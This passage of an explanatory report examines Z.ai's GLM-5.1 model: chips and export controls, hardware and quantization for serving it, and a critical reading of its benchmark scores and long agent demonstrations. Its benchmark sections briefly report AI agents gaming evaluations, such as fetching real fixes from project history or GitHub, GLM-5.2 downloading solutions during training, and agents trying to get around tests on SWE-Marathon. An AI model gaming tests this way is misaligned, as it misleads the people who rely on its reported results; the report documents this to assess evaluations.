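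It would also support the argument that the controls help Huawei by giving it customers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that "to concede that market" was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. Every company that adapts its software to Ascend makes the next company's work easier. Gary Ng, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Shen that reliance on Chinese suppliers might slow China's AI developers but was helping the country build an entire domestic supply chain.

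Supporters of the controls would answer that the policy can work without making any single training run impossible. At Huawei's measured rate, GLM-5's base model needs about 33 million chip-hours on the 910B, compared with about 5 million on the H800. A developer that needs six times as many chip-hours per run can run fewer experiments and has fewer chips left for its customers. Newer Nvidia chips widen the gap. Alderson estimates that Chinese developers need about ten Ascend chips to match one from Nvidia's current Rubin generation.

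There is evidence of this scarcity. In December 2026 the founder of the Chinese developer MiniMax gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited computing power, according to Chi and Xu. But China still gets chips in large numbers. The same article reports shipments of about 2 million AI chips for data centers in the first half of 2026, with a growing share of them Chinese. The 10,000 chips that could have trained GLM-5 are half a percent of that.

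Even proof that a model was trained on Ascend chips wouldn't show that China can make such chips without foreign help. In 2025 the research firm TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and found processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. If Z.ai had trained on chips like these, the result would reflect stockpiled foreign parts and gaps in export-control enforcement as much as Chinese manufacturing.

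A good model from a Chinese cluster may owe part of its quality to work done on Nvidia chips, because its training data may include the output of American models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, found increasingly sophisticated ways of using that output to train Chinese models. This can save some of the computing power a developer would otherwise need.

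Proof that Z.ai had used Nvidia chips wouldn't show that the export controls work either, since the company could have bought or rented them legally. It is more useful to judge the controls by how many models of this size Chinese companies can train and serve each year, and by how far those models trail the best American ones. Knowing who made the chips used for GLM-5.1 would tell us only a small part of that.

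## What does it take to run GLM-5.1, on Ascend or on Nvidia chips?

Running GLM-5.1 at a useful speed takes at least one server with eight AI chips. All 754 billion parameters have to fit in memory, so the choice of machine depends mainly on how many bits each parameter takes up.

### Matching the weights to a machine

The weights take up 1.5 terabytes in the BF16 format, which uses two bytes per parameter. Z.ai also publishes an FP8 version, which uses one byte per parameter. Storing the experts at four bits per parameter and everything else at one byte would reduce the total to about 385 gigabytes.

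| Weights | Size | Machine | Its memory | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,508 GB | Two servers with eight Nvidia H200s each | 2,256 GB | 748 GB |
| BF16 | 1,508 GB | Two Huawei Atlas 800 A3 servers | 2,048 GB | 540 GB |
| FP8 | 754 GB | One server with eight H200s | 1,128 GB | 374 GB |
| 4-bit experts | 385 GB | One Atlas 800 A3 (eight 910Cs) | 1,024 GB | 639 GB |
| 4-bit experts | 385 GB | One Atlas 800 A2 (eight 910Bs) | 512 GB | 127 GB |

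Real 4-bit files are larger than this estimate because they also contain scaling factors and often keep more parts at higher precision. Pipeshift's *How to Deploy GLM-5.2 for Low-Latency Inference* gives about 465 gigabytes in Nvidia's 4-bit format for GLM-5.2, which is almost exactly the same size as GLM-5.1.

vLLM's recipe *GLM-5.1* puts the minimum for FP8 at 893 gigabytes, which is 744 plus a fifth for everything besides the weights. GMI Cloud, a company that rents out chips, mentions ten H100s as an alternative to eight H200s, but ten H100s have only 800 gigabytes. SGLang's guide *GLM-5* calls for 16.

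Each user's text also needs a KV cache, which takes about 22 gigabytes for a full context window. All of the model's attention heads read the same compressed cache, so if the server divides the heads among the chips, every chip needs its own copy. Each H200 has 47 gigabytes left after its share of the weights, so eight H200s set up this way can hold at most two full windows. Their combined free memory would fit 17 if the caches didn't have to be copied.

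When Z.ai generated rollouts for GLM-5, it avoided the copies by having each chip run all the attention heads for its own group of requests. Each chip then has to store all the attention weights, which would leave about 35 gigabytes of memory free on an H200. That is enough for one full context window per chip, or eight for the server.

The cache is also why 4-bit experts are useful on Ascend. The 8-bit weights would fit on an Atlas 800 A3 but leave only 17 gigabytes on each of its 16 processor dies, less than the cache for one full context window needs. With 4-bit experts, each die has about 40 gigabytes free. In vLLM's *GLM-5 & GLM-5.1*, the example for the A3 allows 200,000 tokens of context, while the example for the older A2, which has 16 gigabytes free per chip, allows 32,768.

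### Rounding numbers to four bits

Quantization stores each number as a small integer, and a group of numbers shares one scale. To restore a number, the chip multiplies the integer by the scale. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.70. If the 4-bit integers run from −7 to 7, the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. With 8-bit integers from −127 to 127, it is 0.70 / 127 = 0.0055.

| Original weight | 4-bit integer | Restored | 8-bit integer | Restored |
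|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 22 | 0.121 |
| −0.33 | −3 | −0.30 | −60 | −0.331 |
| 0.06 | 1 | 0.10 | 11 | 0.061 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 127 | 0.700 |

The largest error is 0.04 with four bits and about 0.001 with eight. Outliers make the errors much larger. If the last weight were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the 4-bit scale would be 1, and the other three weights would become zero.

For Ascend, Z.ai used Huawei's tool msModelSlim to give GLM-5's attention and dense blocks 8-bit weights and its experts 4-bit weights. The activations, or intermediate results, are 8-bit in both cases. The experts' combination of 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations is called W4A8. According to Futu, sensitive parts such as the routers can stay at higher precision.

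A method called QuaRot reduces the outliers by multiplying a list of numbers by a rotation matrix, which spreads a single large value over the whole list. In a list of 4,096 numbers, for example, an outlier of 64 can become a contribution of 1 or −1 to every entry. QuaRot also applies the opposite rotation to the weights in advance. This cancels the first rotation, so the result would be exactly the same if there were no rounding.

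The *GLM-5* report says that 4-bit experts cause no "significant accuracy loss", but gives no test scores for them and doesn't explain why rounding should harm the experts less than it harms attention. One likely reason is that each token's result in a layer combines the outputs of nine experts, so their rounding errors partly cancel out. Errors in attention may do more damage because they can change which earlier tokens the model uses. Going from eight bits to four also saves 369 gigabytes in the experts, but would save only about 8 in all the other parts together.

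### Training the model to expect rounding

Z.ai also used quantization-aware training during supervised fine-tuning to prepare GLM-5 for 4-bit weights. This method usually keeps a precise copy of each weight but makes predictions with a rounded one. If a weight of 0.12 is rounded to 0.10, the error affects the predictions, and training adjusts the precise weights to compensate. Ordinary quantization rounds the weights only after training, so training can't compensate for the error.

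Z.ai wrote one rounding routine for training and the final conversion, so both produce identical bits. Otherwise, the model might adapt during training to rounding errors slightly different from those that occur in use.

Reinforcement learning after this stage changed the weights again. The report doesn't mention 4-bit rounding in those later stages, so the model may have lost part of its adaptation to rounding. Z.ai hasn't said whether it repeated the procedure for GLM-5.1.

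### Making it fast on Ascend

A chip runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels. Starting each kernel takes time, and so does writing its result to memory for the next one to read. Z.ai combined some kernels and ran other work in parallel.

Its indexer kernel scores the earlier tokens and selects the top 2,048 in a single program. Separate kernels would have to write the raw scores to memory and read them back. For one new token at the end of a full context window, that is 6.5 million scores, or 13 megabytes, in every layer. The combined kernel also fetches data while it calculates.

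The selected tokens are scattered through the cache. Z.ai's sparse attention kernel collects them and computes the attention in parallel, so the computing units spend less time waiting for data. A third kernel, MLAPO, replaces 13 small operations that prepare the inputs for attention. Over 78 layers, this reduces kernel launches for this step from 1,014 to 78 per pass. MLAPO also keeps Ascend's matrix and vector units busy at the same time.

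Z.ai adapted two serving programs, vLLM-Ascend and SGLang, which accept users' requests and divide the work among the chips. Their main changes reduce other delays:

| Change | Delay it reduces |
|---|---|
| Copying each new token to the server's processor while preparing the next step | The pause between steps |
| Keeping the cache for shared beginnings of texts, partly in the server's ordinary memory | Reading the same instructions or code again |
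| Splitting the exchange of partial results into two parts and calculating meanwhile | Waiting for other chips |
| Drafting several tokens ahead | One full pass for every token |

Not all of these help in every setup. vLLM recommends MLAPO for 8-bit weights, but warns that it takes up extra memory and may not benefit models with 4-bit experts, like the one in Z.ai's single-server setup.

### "Dual-GPU international clusters"

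The *GLM-5* report concludes that one Chinese server performs comparably to "dual-GPU international clusters" and halves deployment costs for long texts. It doesn't name the foreign chips or say what it measured. Futu describes the clusters as dual H100 setups, but two H100s have 160 gigabytes of memory, less than half of what the 4-bit version needs. The comparison is most likely with two servers of eight H100s each, the number that SGLang recommends for FP8.

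On that reading, the claim is plausible for generating text. A busy server reads nearly all the weights at every step. An Atlas 800 A3 can read its 385 gigabytes of weights in about 15 milliseconds, and 16 H100s can read the 754 gigabytes of the FP8 version in about 14. The Ascend server is nearly as fast because its weights are half the size, so running a 4-bit version on the H100s would remove much of this advantage. The 16 H100s should in theory be about two and a half times as fast at reading long prompts, which depends more on calculation.

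The 50 percent saving may come from sparse attention and have nothing to do with Ascend. In its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, Z.ai (legally Knowledge Atlas Technology) attributes a 50 percent cut in deployment costs to sparse attention. The *GLM-5* report makes much the same claim in its passage on sparse attention. If this is the same saving, the comparison is between sparse and dense attention, not between Chinese and foreign chips.

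### What outsiders have measured

SemiAnalysis has measured GLM-5 on Nvidia and AMD chips. The figures below come from its *Running GLM-5 on H200* and *Fastest GPU for GLM-5*, at a speed of 50 tokens per second for each user. They include both input and output tokens.

| Chip | Precision | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 4-bit | 2,988 | $0.21 |
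| Nvidia B200 | 4-bit | 2,792 | $0.17 |
| AMD MI355X | 8-bit | 967 | $0.43 |
| Nvidia H200 | 8-bit | 572 | $0.59 |

The H200 test used prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, and speed depends heavily on such settings. The cloud company Lambda ran the FP8 version on a B200 server with similar prompts and got 6,300 tokens per second, or about 790 per chip if the server had the usual eight.

The ranking includes no Huawei chips. The closest equivalent for Ascend is the test results from SGLang, one of the programs Z.ai adapted. With 4-bit experts on 32 Ascend cards, GLM-5.1 took 25 milliseconds per token, or 40 tokens per second for each user. The prompts had 65,000 tokens, 90 percent of which were already in the cache. An earlier version of SGLang's guide lists 50 milliseconds for prompts of 128,000 tokens. These times show that the model responds at a usable speed on Ascend. They don't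 show the cost, which also depends on how many users the 32 cards serve at once.

There is little evidence on quality. FlagOS, an open-source project for running models on different AI chips, tested GLM-5 with 4-bit experts on Ascend. The model scored 82.32 on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, compared with 86.0 in Z.ai's report. That is a difference of about seven of the test's 198 questions, and some of it could be due to chance or different test settings. A few points lost on long programming tasks would matter more to GLM-5.1's users, but FlagOS's published comparison covers only science and mathematics.

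IndexCache, another shortcut, may reduce accuracy more than quantization does. The example commands for Ascend in vLLM's guide turn it on with a frequency of 4, which appears to keep the indexer in only every fourth layer. When Bai and colleagues did this to GLM-5 without further training, its long-text scores dropped noticeably, so it makes sense to test the model on long texts before relying on these commands.

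### GLM-5.3-Flash on Chinese chips

Z.ai's August 2026 *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* says the company runs models on more than 100,000 Chinese chips and has cut the cost per token by 80 percent since the start of the year. GLM-5.3-Flash was the first model it served to very heavy public traffic on a cluster of only Chinese chips, which suggests that it had not served GLM-5.1 that way at a similar scale.

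During its anonymous test, GLM-5.3-Flash processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days, or about 120 million per second. Spread over 100,000 chips, that would be 1,200 tokens per second per chip, including input. The chips were limited mainly by their memory and bandwidth, so Z.ai's engineers had them do more calculation in order to move and store less data. The announcement says in one place that performance "tripled" and in another that it improved by 300 percent, which would mean it quadrupled.

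Z.ai says the cost per token for coding is now comparable to that of "mainstream imported GPUs", but doesn't name the GPUs or give either cost. All About Industries quotes SemiAnalysis making the same comparison on X, also without measurements. Alderson notes that Z.ai didn't name the chipmaker or publish figures for speed or power. He estimates, without giving a measurement, that Huawei's 910C produces about a fifth as many tokens per watt as current Western chips.

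The reported 80 percent cost cut is hard to reconcile with Z.ai's accounts. Its API business had a gross margin of 18.9 percent in 2025. Z.ai says it cut costs by roughly 80 percent and roughly doubled prices, which would raise the margin to about 92 percent if nothing else changed. The margin for the first half of 2026 was 24.6 percent. Much of the saving may have come late in that period, or the 80 percent may apply to only part of the cost of serving users.

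None of this gives the cost of running GLM-5.1 on Ascend. GLM-5.3-Flash uses 18 billion parameters per token, compared with 40 billion for GLM-5.1, and some of its layers use a less demanding form of attention.

### Renting a server, paying per token or running it at home

A company that wants to keep its code on machines it controls can rent eight H200s. At GMI Cloud's price of $2.60 per chip per hour, they cost $20.80 an hour, or about $15,000 a month. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured, the server would process 16.5 million tokens an hour, for $1.26 per million. That cost applies only if the server is busy day and night, and it doesn't include pay for the engineers who maintain it.

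ApX lists GLM-5.1 from Z.ai at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. With eight input tokens for each output token, as in SemiAnalysis' test, the average is $1.73 per million. The rented server is therefore cheaper than Z.ai only if it is busy more than about 73 percent of the time. Other companies charge less than Z.ai. GMI Cloud counts ten that offer the model, the cheapest at $0.74 per million tokens for a mixture of input and output. For most companies, then, the reason to run GLM-5.1 themselves is to control their data rather than to save money.

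Memory is the obstacle to running GLM-5.1 at home. Even the 4-bit version is more than ten times too large for a consumer graphics card. Programs such as KTransformers can keep the experts in a computer's ordinary memory instead, but the computer needs about 400 gigabytes of it. The processor then has to read almost 13 gigabytes of expert weights for each token. If it reads memory at 100 gigabytes per second, the model can generate at most about eight tokens per second, and a coding task with 100,000 tokens of output would take at least three and a half hours. Z.ai charges 44 cents for the same amount of output, plus a charge for input.

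## How good is GLM-5.1 at software engineering?

When Z.ai released GLM-5.1 in April 2026, it was about as good as the best closed models available at fixing bugs and adding features to existing programs. It did somewhat worse than them on most other tests. It was clearly better than GLM-5 at work that involves tools. The evidence that it can work alone for eight hours is weaker, because it comes from a few demonstrations that Z.ai ran itself. Newer models, including Z.ai's own, have overtaken it.

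### What a task in SWE-Bench Pro looks like

Z.ai's best-known result comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a test built and run by Scale AI, an American company that supplies data for training and testing AI models. The test has 1,865 tasks from 41 software projects. Each task comes from two consecutive versions of a real program, where the second fixes a bug or adds a feature. The model gets the older version, a description of the problem and a list of requirements, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code.

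A program then applies the patch and runs fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, as in GLM-5's training. The score is the percentage of tasks in which every test passes, with no partial credit.

The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, an older and widely used test in which 161 of the 500 tasks need changes to only one or two lines. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reference solutions change 107 lines in four files on average, and that a professional might need hours or days for a task.

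Scale AI published 731 of the tasks. It keeps 858 similar ones secret, along with 276 from startups' private code, so Z.ai can only have tested GLM-5.1 on the public set. The answers to public tasks may be in models' training data. To reduce this risk, Scale AI chose projects with copyleft licenses, which it expected AI developers to avoid. But crawlers can still collect copyleft code, and Z.ai trained GLM-5 on about 10 million issues and pull requests from projects it hasn't listed.

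Earlier models did worse on the startups' code than on the public set. GPT-5's score fell from 23.1 percent to 14.9, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7 to 17.8, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. GLM-5.1 might also do worse on a company's own code than its public score suggests.

### A lead of five tasks

The model card on Hugging Face gives these scores on SWE-Bench Pro:

| Model | Score |
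|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.2 |
| GLM-5 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.8 |

Z.ai called this a new state of the art. But a model's score would change somewhat if Scale AI had picked another 731 tasks of the same kind. The standard error estimates the size of this effect:

√(0.584 × 0.416 / 731) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

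The 95 percent margin is 1.96 times as large, or 3.6 points in each direction. GLM-5.1's range is therefore 54.8 to 62.0, which includes the scores of the next five models in the table.

GLM-5.1's 0.7-point lead over GPT-5.4 amounts to five tasks, about 427 solved against 422. Both models attempted the same tasks, so only the tasks that exactly one of them solved help show which is better. At best, GLM-5.1 solved everything GPT-5.4 did and five more tasks. Even then, two equally good models would split five tasks this unevenly once in 16 tries, which misses the usual threshold for statistical significance of once in 20. The models probably differed on dozens of tasks, in which case a lead of five is almost no evidence that GLM-5.1 is better.

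GLM-5.1 solved 24 more tasks than GLM-5. That difference would be statistically significant if there were fewer than about 150 tasks that one model solved and the other didn't, which is plausible for such closely related models.

OpenAI had recommended this benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after an audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30 percent of the public tasks are broken. AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks. Human engineers counted 249, with five of them reviewing each suspicious task. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details missing from the task description. Others check too little and accept incomplete solutions.

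If all of these tasks were impossible, no model could score much above 70 percent. The best score by the time of the audit was 80.3 percent, so models evidently pass some of the broken tasks. With more than 200 doubtful tasks, a lead of five tasks is weak evidence of better programming ability.

### The same model with different scores

A model needs a program, often called a harness, that shows it the files, runs its commands and returns the results. Z.ai ran GLM-5.1 in the open-source harness OpenHands with a 200,000-token context window, according to *GLM-5.1*, a page from the AI browser maker Tabbit. The figure for GPT-5.4 matches the one OpenAI reported, so it probably comes from OpenAI's own setup.

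The choice of harness can change a score by more than the differences between scores in Z.ai's table. The following SWE-Bench Pro scores come from Scale Labs, the model card and *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, a paper from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit.

| Who reported the score | Harness | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale Labs | mini-swe-agent | 59.1 | 51.9 |
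| CAIS | Terminus-2 | 50.5 | 56.7 |
| CAIS | Codex | 54.7 | |
| The model's developer | Its own choice | 57.7 | 53.4 |
| Z.ai | Not the same for every model | 57.7 | 57.3 |

GPT-5.4 is seven points ahead of Opus 4.6 in Scale's test and six points behind it in CAIS's. GLM-5.1 would be ahead of both models in some rows and behind GPT-5.4 in one, but its score would also change with the harness. Scale's leaderboard would give the fairest comparison, but its only GLM entry is GLM-4.6, at 9.7 percent. An earlier leaderboard, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, has the older GLM-4.5 at 35.5. Different limits on turns and cost probably explain most of that gap, since Scale limited some models to 50 turns and allowed others 250.

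CAIS also found that agents with free use of the command line could cheat by looking up the real fix in the project's stored history or downloading the corrected code from GitHub. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub. Tabbit's list of Z.ai's settings includes a check for forbidden commands on another test, NL2Repo, but none on SWE-Bench Pro. This doesn't show that GLM-5.1 cheated, but its successor, GLM-5.2, did download solutions from GitHub during training.

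### What changed between GLM-5 and GLM-5.1

The model card also allows a comparison of the two GLM models on other tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5 | GLM-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce known security flaws | 48.3 | 68.7 | 66.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete tasks on the command line | 56.2 | 63.5 | 65.4 |
| NL2Repo | Write a whole project from a description | 35.9 | 42.7 | 49.8 |
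| BrowseComp, with a shortened history | Research questions on the web | 75.9 | 79.3 | 84.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix or extend an existing program | 55.1 | 58.4 | 57.3 |
| Tool-Decathlon | Use a wide range of tools | 38.0 | 40.7 | 47.2 |
| MCP-Atlas | Use outside tools through a standard interface | 69.2 | 71.8 | 73.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 86.0 | 86.2 | 91.3 |
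| AIME 2026 | Solve competition mathematics | 95.4 | 95.3 | 95.6 |
| HMMT, February 2026 | Solve competition mathematics | 82.8 | 82.6 | 84.3 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | Solve competition mathematics | 96.9 | 94.0 | 96.3 |

The new training mainly improved the model at tasks where it uses the result of each action to choose the next. The three mathematics scores in the table fell slightly, and a fourth, on IMOAnswerBench, rose from 82.5 to 83.8. These changes are probably due to chance, because they are small and the tests have few problems.

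GLM-5.1's largest gain by far is on CyberGym. The benchmark has 1,507 tasks, so chance can't explain a difference of 20 points. The gain also matters for misuse because anyone can download the weights. GLM-5.1's first place is less certain. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 refused some tasks on safety grounds, which probably lowered their scores. GPT-5.4 still scored 66.3, only 2.4 points below GLM-5.1.

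Z.ai's model cards give different scores for GLM-5. *GLM-5-FP8*, a copy of the card from February, lists 43.2 on CyberGym and 67.8 on MCP-Atlas, while the April card lists 48.3 and 69.2. Z.ai seems to have tested GLM-5 again with newer software. It didn't change the CyberGym scores of its competitors DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, so the newer software may have helped only Z.ai's models. The cards' AIME scores, 92.7 and 95.4, are not directly comparable because the first covers only one of the competition's two rounds.

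GLM-5.1 scores 7.3 points higher than GLM-5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but some of that gain may come from extra time and context. In February, Z.ai gave GLM-5 two hours and a context window of 128,000 tokens for each task. By April, the settings were three hours and 200,000 tokens, but both model cards list the same score for GLM-5, 56.2. Z.ai most likely reused the February result.

Z.ai's documentation page, *GLM-5.1*, describes the model as "overall aligned with Claude Opus 4.6", but "slightly behind" would be more accurate. The model card lists scores for both models on 16 tests, counting the two Terminal-Bench rows as one. GLM-5.1 leads on SWE-Bench Pro, CyberGym and IMOAnswerBench and trails on the other 13, many of them by small margins.

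### The database: 50 turns against 655 rounds

Z.ai also published three long runs to show that the model keeps improving its work when it has more time. In the first, GLM-5.1 had to write a fast vector database, a program that finds the entries most similar to a given one. According to VentureBeat's *Is China picking back up the open source AI baton?*, the model started with Rust code whose main functions were empty. The search used a standard set of one million entries and had to return at least 95 percent of the correct matches.

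In the standard version of this test, a model gets 50 turns. The best result was 3,547 queries per second, by Claude Opus 4.6. Z.ai removed the limit for GLM-5.1 and let it decide when to submit a new version for measurement. It made 655 rounds of changes with more than 6,000 tool calls. Lushbinary lists the speed after the first large changes:

| Stage | Queries per second |
|---|---|
| Search only clusters of similar entries, stored in half as many bytes | 6,400 |
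| Use one thread for each query instead of several | 10,400 |
| Score entries roughly with 8-bit numbers, then rescore the best ones precisely | 13,400 |
| Final version | 21,500 |

GLM-5.1's final version is six times as fast as Opus 4.6's, but Opus 4.6 had 50 turns and GLM-5.1 made more than 6,000 tool calls. The comparison shows how much GLM-5.1 gained from the extra time. Opus 4.6 might also have kept improving with more turns, so we can't tell from this result which model is better at the task.

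According to Z.ai's documentation, the final speed was 6.9 times that of the "initial production version". This implies that GLM-5.1's first complete version handled about 3,100 queries per second, slightly fewer than Opus 4.6's best. The two models may have performed similarly at first, with nearly all of the difference coming from the additional rounds.

The run is still impressive. Many programs get stuck after the obvious improvements, and going from 3,100 to 21,500 required changes to the design as well as the settings. But the task was unusually favorable, because the model could measure its progress exactly after every attempt.

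### KernelBench: the fairest of the long tests

In the second run, GLM-5.1 rewrote machine-learning programs to run faster on an Nvidia H100 chip. The programs came from KernelBench Level 3, which has 50 problems, each a complete neural network such as MobileNet or VGG, two older image-recognition models. GLM-5.1 could use up to 1,200 turns on each problem, according to *GLM-5.1 Excels in Long-Horizon Agentic Coding*, an AI-written summary of Z.ai's blog post. Z.ai checked the results for tricks that would make a program appear faster than it was.

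| | Average speedup |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.8 |
| GLM-5 | 2.6 |
| PyTorch's automatic optimizer | 1.49 |

The average is a geometric mean, which keeps one huge speedup from dominating the result. For example, speedups of 2 and 8 average to 4 instead of 5.

This is better evidence than the database run because all four models worked on the same 50 problems, and Z.ai plotted their progress over the same 1,200 tool calls. GLM-5.1's programs ran about 38 percent faster than GLM-5's on average. GLM-5 and Opus 4.5 stopped improving early, while GLM-5.1 and Opus 4.6 continued for longer. This supports Z.ai's main claim that the new weights make better use of extra time. But Opus 4.6 did better than GLM-5.1, and according to The Decoder it still had room to improve at the end.

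### A desktop in eight hours

For the third run, Z.ai asked GLM-5.1 to build a Linux-style desktop that runs in a web browser, with no starting code or further instructions. After each round, the software around the model had it review its work and decide what to add or fix. No human tested or reviewed the code along the way. The first usable result appeared after 20 minutes, according to Futu. By the end, the desktop had windows, a file browser, a terminal, a text editor, a system monitor, a calculator and games.

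Futu's article equates this with a week's work for four developers but doesn't explain the estimate. Nobody scored the desktop or measured how many of its features worked, how secure it was, or how hard it would be to change. Z.ai also didn't publish another model's attempt at the same task. It reported only that most models stop after a taskbar and a few placeholder windows.

A long agent run can produce a convincing demonstration but code that is hard to maintain, as an earlier experiment showed. In early 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents build a web browser in a week, and they wrote more than three million lines of code. The Decoder reports that the Software Improvement Group analyzed the code and ranked it in the bottom 5 percent for maintainability among all the systems the group had evaluated.

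### What "eight hours" measures

The eight hours are the elapsed time of one run. Z.ai's documentation calls GLM-5.1 "one of the few models" able to work for that long and the first from China, but it doesn't describe the standard for this comparison.

How long a model takes to do a task depends partly on the speed of the server. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, recorded an output speed of 82.7 tokens per second for GLM-5.1, according to Tabbit. At that rate, the model could generate about 2.4 million tokens in eight hours. A server half as fast would need 16 hours for the same work, but the model would be no more capable. The harness also matters, because a program that repeatedly prompts for improvements can keep almost any model running.

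METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long skilled people need for each of its test tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Z.ai's eight-hour figure doesn't specify how long a person would need or how often the model succeeds, so it can't be compared with METR's.

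Success rates on very long tasks were low even for better models. *SWE-Marathon*, published in June 2026, has 20 software tasks on which agents used an average of 27 million tokens per attempt, input and output combined. The best coding agents solved fewer than 30 percent of the tasks. In 13.8 percent of attempts, agents tried to get around the tests instead of doing the work.

In Vending Bench 2, a long test outside software, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. GLM-5.1 ended with $5,634, compared with $4,432 for GLM-5, $6,144 for GPT-5.4 and $8,018 for Claude Opus 4.6. As on KernelBench, GLM-5.1 improved substantially on GLM-5 but remained behind Opus 4.6.

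### Independent tests and long contexts

Z.ai ran or chose nearly all of these tests. Outside testers mostly agree that the model is strong, but they are less sure how well it performs in long sessions.

When GLM-5.1 was released, it ranked just behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-sized model, on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, according to The Decoder. That suggests a slightly lower rank than Z.ai's comparison with the larger Opus 4.6 does. Tabbit reports that GLM-5.1 had an index score of 41 on 20 August and was wordy and relatively expensive to run.

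Gert Labs, which runs its own tests of AI models, wrote in a Hacker News discussion titled *GLM-5.1* that the model was competitive with leading ones both when it answered in a single attempt and when it worked as an agent. But Gert Labs found the single attempts more impressive, "contrary to the model card". The finding was provisional, since the company posted it a day after the release and was still adding samples. It suspected the causes were "context rot", a decline in quality as a session gets longer, and that Z.ai had trained the model too heavily on a standard set of tools, which could make it less adaptable when a harness offers different ones.

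In Reddit reviews collected by Tabbit, users reported similar problems, including unstable behavior and formatting mistakes once the context passed 100,000 tokens. Reviewers disagreed about how well GLM-5.1 handled very large codebases and difficult debugging. In one test of three models, it built the best-looking industrial dashboard but needed a second round of corrections.

These complaints are anecdotes, and some of the trouble may have come from particular hosts or harnesses, but they match what Z.ai found in its own tests of GLM-5 on web research. They are also compatible with the successful long runs, because the harness probably shortened the history and the model may never have had to work with a nearly full context. Someone who pastes 150,000 tokens of code into a session doesn't benefit from that shortening. It's therefore safer to keep sessions short or summarize them regularly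 than to rely on the full window.

### Where it stands in December 2026

GLM-5.1 held the top published score on SWE-Bench Pro for nine days, according to *GLM-5.1*, a blog post on Hashnode. Scores have risen a lot since then. The scores below come from the model card, Z.ai's page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro* and Morph (2026). Most are results that developers reported for their own models, using different harnesses.

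| Model | Score reported by | Weights | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Closed | 80.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | Closed | 69.2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | November 2026 | Closed | 67.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | November 2026 | Open | 62.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open | 62.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | Open | 58.4 |

The gap of more than 21 points to Claude Fable 5 is far too large to be sampling error and larger than any difference between harnesses in the earlier table. Closed models newer than Fable 5 have come out since June.

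GLM-5.1 seems to have lost much less ground to other open models, but SWE-Bench Pro probably understates the difference. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revised version of the command-line test, Z.ai reports a score of 62.0 for GLM-5.1 and 81.0 for GLM-5.2, a model of almost the same size that came ten weeks later. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.0.

Z.ai's later models improved further. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, released in August, scored 50 percent higher than GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's own coding test. *GLM-5.3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol en DeepSWE* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Together, a company that hosts AI models, compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks. GLM-5.3 solved 69.0 percent at the first attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.7 percent. With four attempts per task, GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead,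 at 87.6 percent to 85.8 percent. Each attempt cost $3.99 with GLM-5.3 and $8.37 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These results show how close Z.ai was to the leading companies in August, but they don't apply to GLM-5.1.

Companies that host models have begun to stop offering GLM-5.1. Doubleword retired it on 30 October and recommends GLM-5.3 instead. Doubleword's page *GLM-5.1* gives the model 26.1 points on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, down from 41 in August. The drop probably reflects a change in how the index is calculated, since the model's weights are the same.

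GLM-5.2 needs about the same hardware as GLM-5.1, accepts five times as much context and scores higher on both programming tests on which Z.ai compares them, so a team choosing a model now has little reason to pick GLM-5.1. Teams that already run GLM-5.1 on their own servers can keep using it, and it will perform as well as it did in April.

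## What does the MIT license allow, and what was not released?

The MIT license lets anyone use GLM-5.1 for any purpose, change it and sell it, without paying Z.ai or asking permission. The only condition is that every copy keeps a short notice. But Z.ai didn't publish the training data or most of the training code, so GLM-5.1 has open weights but doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI.

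### The license clause by clause

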